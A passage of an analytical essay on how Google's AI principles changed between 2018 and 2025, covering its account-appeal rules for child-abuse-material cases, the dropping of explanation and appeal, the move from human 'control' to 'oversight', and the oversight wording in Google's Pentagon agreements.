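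EFF also cited figures from LinkedIn and Facebook. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021, but manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases. In a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, 75% had sent images without malice, for example out of outrage. The Facebook figure is weaker evidence of software errors, because someone can share a real abuse image to express outrage. Neither figure gives an error rate for Google, whose staff review newly identified images before acting on them.

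### Google's current appeal rules

Google's rules now include a more definite right of appeal. Google says that when it disables an account over child abuse material, it notifies the user and explains how to appeal. It will consider up to two appeals. The user can add information to the second, and a Google reviewer will look at the case again. If either appeal succeeds, Google restores the account.

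Google can also take milder steps than closing an account, such as issuing a warning or restricting some services. Similarly, for other breaches of its rules in Google Photos, Google's *File an appeal for a policy enforcement* explains that the company may stop others from seeing a photo in a shared album while still letting the owner download it. The owner can then appeal without losing the rest of the account, including the evidence.

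For disabled accounts in general, Google's *Your account is disabled* says users will find an explanation and a button to start an appeal when they sign in. This process comes much closer to the 2018 promise than anything Google listed for Bard. It is also more specific, because the rules for child abuse cases state how many appeals a person gets and what happens if one succeeds.

The rules still leave a lot to Google's discretion. They set no deadline for a decision, which matters to someone who has lost their email. Google does not promise to have a doctor look at a photo the user says is medical, or to give detailed reasons for rejecting an appeal. Anyone who appeals must agree to let Google examine the data in their account, though it would be difficult to judge the case otherwise. A parent in Mark's position could now send Google the police finding with a second appeal, but if the reviewer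 rejected that appeal, Google would close any further ones.

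## What the February 2025 revision kept and dropped

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives and four excluded applications with a shorter text under three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment", and "Collaborative progress, together". The new text kept feedback and a form of human control from the accountability objective but dropped explanation and appeal.

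### Google's reasons

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post that also introduced that year's progress report. They wrote that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use and countless organisations build on. Meanwhile the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democratic countries had published their own AI frameworks. Hassabis and Manyika also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They thought companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

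The argument about competition is relevant to weapons and surveillance, but has little to do with whether someone can appeal an account closure. If anything, the growth in AI use is a reason to promise more opportunities to appeal, since automated decisions now affect more people.

A better defence of the deletion is that when thousands of firms turn one Google model into their own products, Google often cannot explain or reopen a decision it never saw. That would have justified limiting the promise to Google's own products, but it hardly justifies removing it. Google could also say that outside frameworks now provide this accountability. The NIST risk framework, on which Google based its 2025 report, recommends ways for users and affected communities to appeal. But the framework is voluntary, and Hassabis and Manyika did not mention its recommendations on appeals.

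The blog post announcing the revision did not mention the deleted exclusions either. When AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred the news agency to the same post, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). So Google gave no reason for dropping explanation and appeal when it announced the revision.

### The two texts side by side

The closest thing to a successor to the 2018 promise is a single bullet point, in which Google lists "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" as part of pursuing AI responsibly.

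| Point | 2018 objective | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Be accountable to people" | "Responsible development and deployment" |
| Feedback | "appropriate opportunities for feedback" | "feedback mechanisms" |
| Explanation | "relevant explanations" | Absent |
| Appeal | "appeal" | Absent |
| Human control | "appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |
| Checks for harm | None in this objective | "due diligence" |
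| What the measures should serve | "people", in the heading | "user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights |

The words "explanation", "appeal", "accountable", "control" and "transparency" appear nowhere in the revised document. The 2018 objective on privacy included notice, consent, and "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". Google reduced this to promoting privacy and security. The new principles mention people only as those whom AI assists, empowers, inspires and benefits.

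The revision made a small change to the wording on feedback, replacing "opportunity" with "feedback mechanism". An opportunity for feedback is something a person has, whereas a feedback mechanism can be any means of getting information back to Google, including usage logs that nobody knowingly sends. The new phrase fairly describes how Google already used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to find faults.

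The change from "direction and control" to "oversight" matters more. Direction means people decide what a system should do, and control means they can make it do something else. Oversight usually means people watch the system and can step in, but a manager who only reads a monthly report might also claim to oversee it. The looser word suits AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. It also makes it easier for Google to say it has complied.

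Google also changed the grammar. In 2018 it wrote that its AI technologies "will be subject to" human control. The new bullet point begins with "Implementing", so it reads more as a description of how Google works than as a promise about every system. Google kept the word "appropriate" but still gave no test for what is appropriate.

Explanation remained part of Google's practice. Google's February 2025 progress report listed "lack of explainability" among the risks its teams look for before a launch, and the company's rules on disabled accounts still offer an appeal. The revision therefore closed no known route to an appeal, but it removed the company-wide promise that a critic could cite against a product without one.

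Google kept its rule that the likely benefits of its AI must substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and in the 2025 report it called this test "core" to the principles. Like the risk framework that Google's reviewers adopted in 2022, the test adds up the effects on everyone, so it cannot replace a way for the few people a system wrongs to appeal.

### From "people" to "user goals"

Under the new text, human oversight should serve "user goals, social responsibility" and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. When a bank runs a lending model, the bank is the user, and it may want to process refusals cheaply. The rejected applicant's interests fall under social responsibility, and Google decides what that requires.

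Accountability would let the applicant demand reasons, but Google can be socially responsible towards her without hearing from her, for example by testing the model for bias before selling it. Those tests may help her more than an explanation would, but if they miss the bias that affects her, they give her no basis for demanding an answer.

Google had already narrowed "people" to users in one translation. On Google's Chinese site for developers, the heading of the accountability objective translates as "Be responsible to users". The sentence below it offers users appropriate opportunities to give feedback, obtain explanations and submit appeals, so the translator took "opportunities" to cover all three. In July 2026 the site still displayed the 2018 principles, including the ban on weapons, probably because nobody had updated the page.

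The case of Mark, the father whose account Google closed over medical photos of his son, shows how much the rewording could matter. Under the 2018 text, he could argue that Google owed him a relevant explanation and an appeal, although Google could reply that neither was appropriate. Under the 2025 text, Google could answer that its employees had looked at the photos, that he had been able to write to the company, and that reporting suspected child abuse was socially responsible. His goal as a user, getting the account back, would carry little weight against protecting children, so he would have to base his complaint on due diligence or human rights.

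### Whether due diligence and human rights make the text stronger

That complaint might be justified. Due diligence has a fairly settled meaning in business and human rights, which comes from the Guiding Principles that the United Nations endorsed in 2011. A company looks for ways its work could harm people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked, and reports on it. The principles also call for a company that has caused such harm to help put it right, and they recommend complaint procedures for this.

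On this reading, the new text is stronger than the old one. It protects people who are not users, and it gives outsiders a standard that Google did not write, which the old text's word "appropriate" did not. It also restores a kind of appeal for serious cases, because putting a harm right requires somebody to reconsider what happened.

Google's 2025 revision did not cite the UN principles or use the phrase "human rights due diligence", and in ordinary business "due diligence" can mean any careful check before a deal. Google had already mentioned human rights in 2018, when it ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Because that ban applied only to a technology's purpose, it did not cover a lending model that refused people by mistake. The 2025 wording covers all of Google's AI, but it is weaker than a ban because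 Google commits only to measures that "align with" those principles of law and human rights.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The centre wanted Google to justify the change and detail its planned safeguards. "Almost meaningless" is a little harsh, given what due diligence could include, but the request for details is sound because outsiders cannot judge due diligence without knowing what the company examined or found. The 2018 promise was more useful to a person with a grievance because it mentioned appeal, which a lawyer might infer from the revision but which the revision does not state.

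### Reactions to the revision

Most of the coverage was about weapons, which appear in the headlines of Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, had the same concern. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), EPIC objected to the "imprecise commitments" in Google's announcement and urged the company to honour the earlier ones, but did not discuss feedback, explanation or appeal.

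EFF came closer to the subject when it wrote, about weapons that choose their own targets, that "AI cannot be accountable for its actions". The same objection applies to Google's 2018 heading, which listed being accountable as something AI should do, when only the people who build and run a system can answer for it. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* was unusual in listing "be accountable to people" among the lost commitments, along with the other six objectives.

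The emphasis on weapons was reasonable, because removing a firm ban is easier to describe than removing a vague objective. Still, far more people have accounts that Google's software might close than will ever encounter an autonomous weapon.

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, asked the most direct question about the new wording in a letter to Pichai on 19 February 2025 (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Several of their seven questions concerned weapons, surveillance and other harmful uses. In the fifth, they quoted the bullet point on human oversight and asked for "a detailed description" of how Google would uphold it. They also asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and "impacted communities" about any AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

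The press release from the Office of Senator Merkley, *Senators Markey, Merkley, Welch Press Google on Changes to AI Commitments* (2025), presented the letter as a response to broken promises about "potentially harmful and dangerous AI technologies". The senators did not ask why Google had dropped explanation and appeal, but to answer their fifth question fully, Google would have had to say who does the overseeing, what they can stop, and what happens to the feedback. The senators asked for a reply by 7 March. Neither they nor Google appear to have published one, and companies are not obliged to answer letters of this kind.

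### The same words in 2026

Google does not seem to have changed the bullet point since. ConductAtlas, a website that stores copies of company policies, saved the same sentence in September 2026 and had recorded no change to the document by 21 October.

Google has continued to cite the principles. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026), who lead trust and safety at Google and responsibility at Google DeepMind, called the principles "north star standards" for research, product development and business decisions. In the report itself, Google wrote that its AI launches go through expert reviews "guided by our AI Principles".

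Google uses "oversight" in several senses in the report. It calls the rule that the Chrome agent must ask the user before making a payment "mandatory human oversight." In the foreword, oversight means Google's own experts examining its most advanced systems with the help of automated tests. Elsewhere, Google describes research on using AI to help people maintain oversight of highly capable systems, and on agents that might trade with one another too fast for people to oversee directly.

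These are all reasonable uses of the term, but they protect different people. The Chrome user makes the decision herself, while Google's experts can protect everyone a model affects, but only if they find a fault before launch.

### Human oversight in the Pentagon agreements

Google's military contracts make the phrase more important. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The government had not yet released the documents on Google's later work on classified networks, so press reports are the main public source for their wording.

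In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. More than 580 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse such a deal. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reported that the two sides agreed the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

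This wording combines the two versions of Google's principles, with "control" from 2018, "oversight" from 2025 and "appropriate" from both. But the humans it refers to work for the customer. Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms in its own Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

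The condition is also troubling if "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to surveillance as well as to weapons, because it would then imply that domestic mass surveillance is acceptable with suitable supervision. Its "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" that lawyers use for a binding duty. Axios reported that Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

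A serious argument for Google's position is that in a democracy, elected officials and courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier with a veto over operations would answer only to its shareholders. Google also proposed extra contract language to prevent some uses of its AI, Erin Woo of The Information reported during the talks. In February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, so its reviewers could evidently still stop a military project.

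In the drone contest, however, the reviewers knew what the product was for, whereas Google's staff cannot see what the Pentagon does with Gemini on a classified network. One Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that their work might now harm people "with not enough oversight". If Google does not know about a use, it cannot apply its principles by weighing the benefits against the risks or checking the use against human rights law.

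Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. Turner also objected to an interview in which Hassabis, who had co-written the post announcing the changes, said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against risks and refers to international law, which is true. But the remark is wrong about the accountability objective, because Google promised opportunities for appeal in 2018 and no longer does.

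In October 2026 Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported this statement and also quoted the view of Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned that month, that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified work. Both accounts can be true, because Google can review a contract carefully before signing it and still have no power to stop a particular use afterwards.
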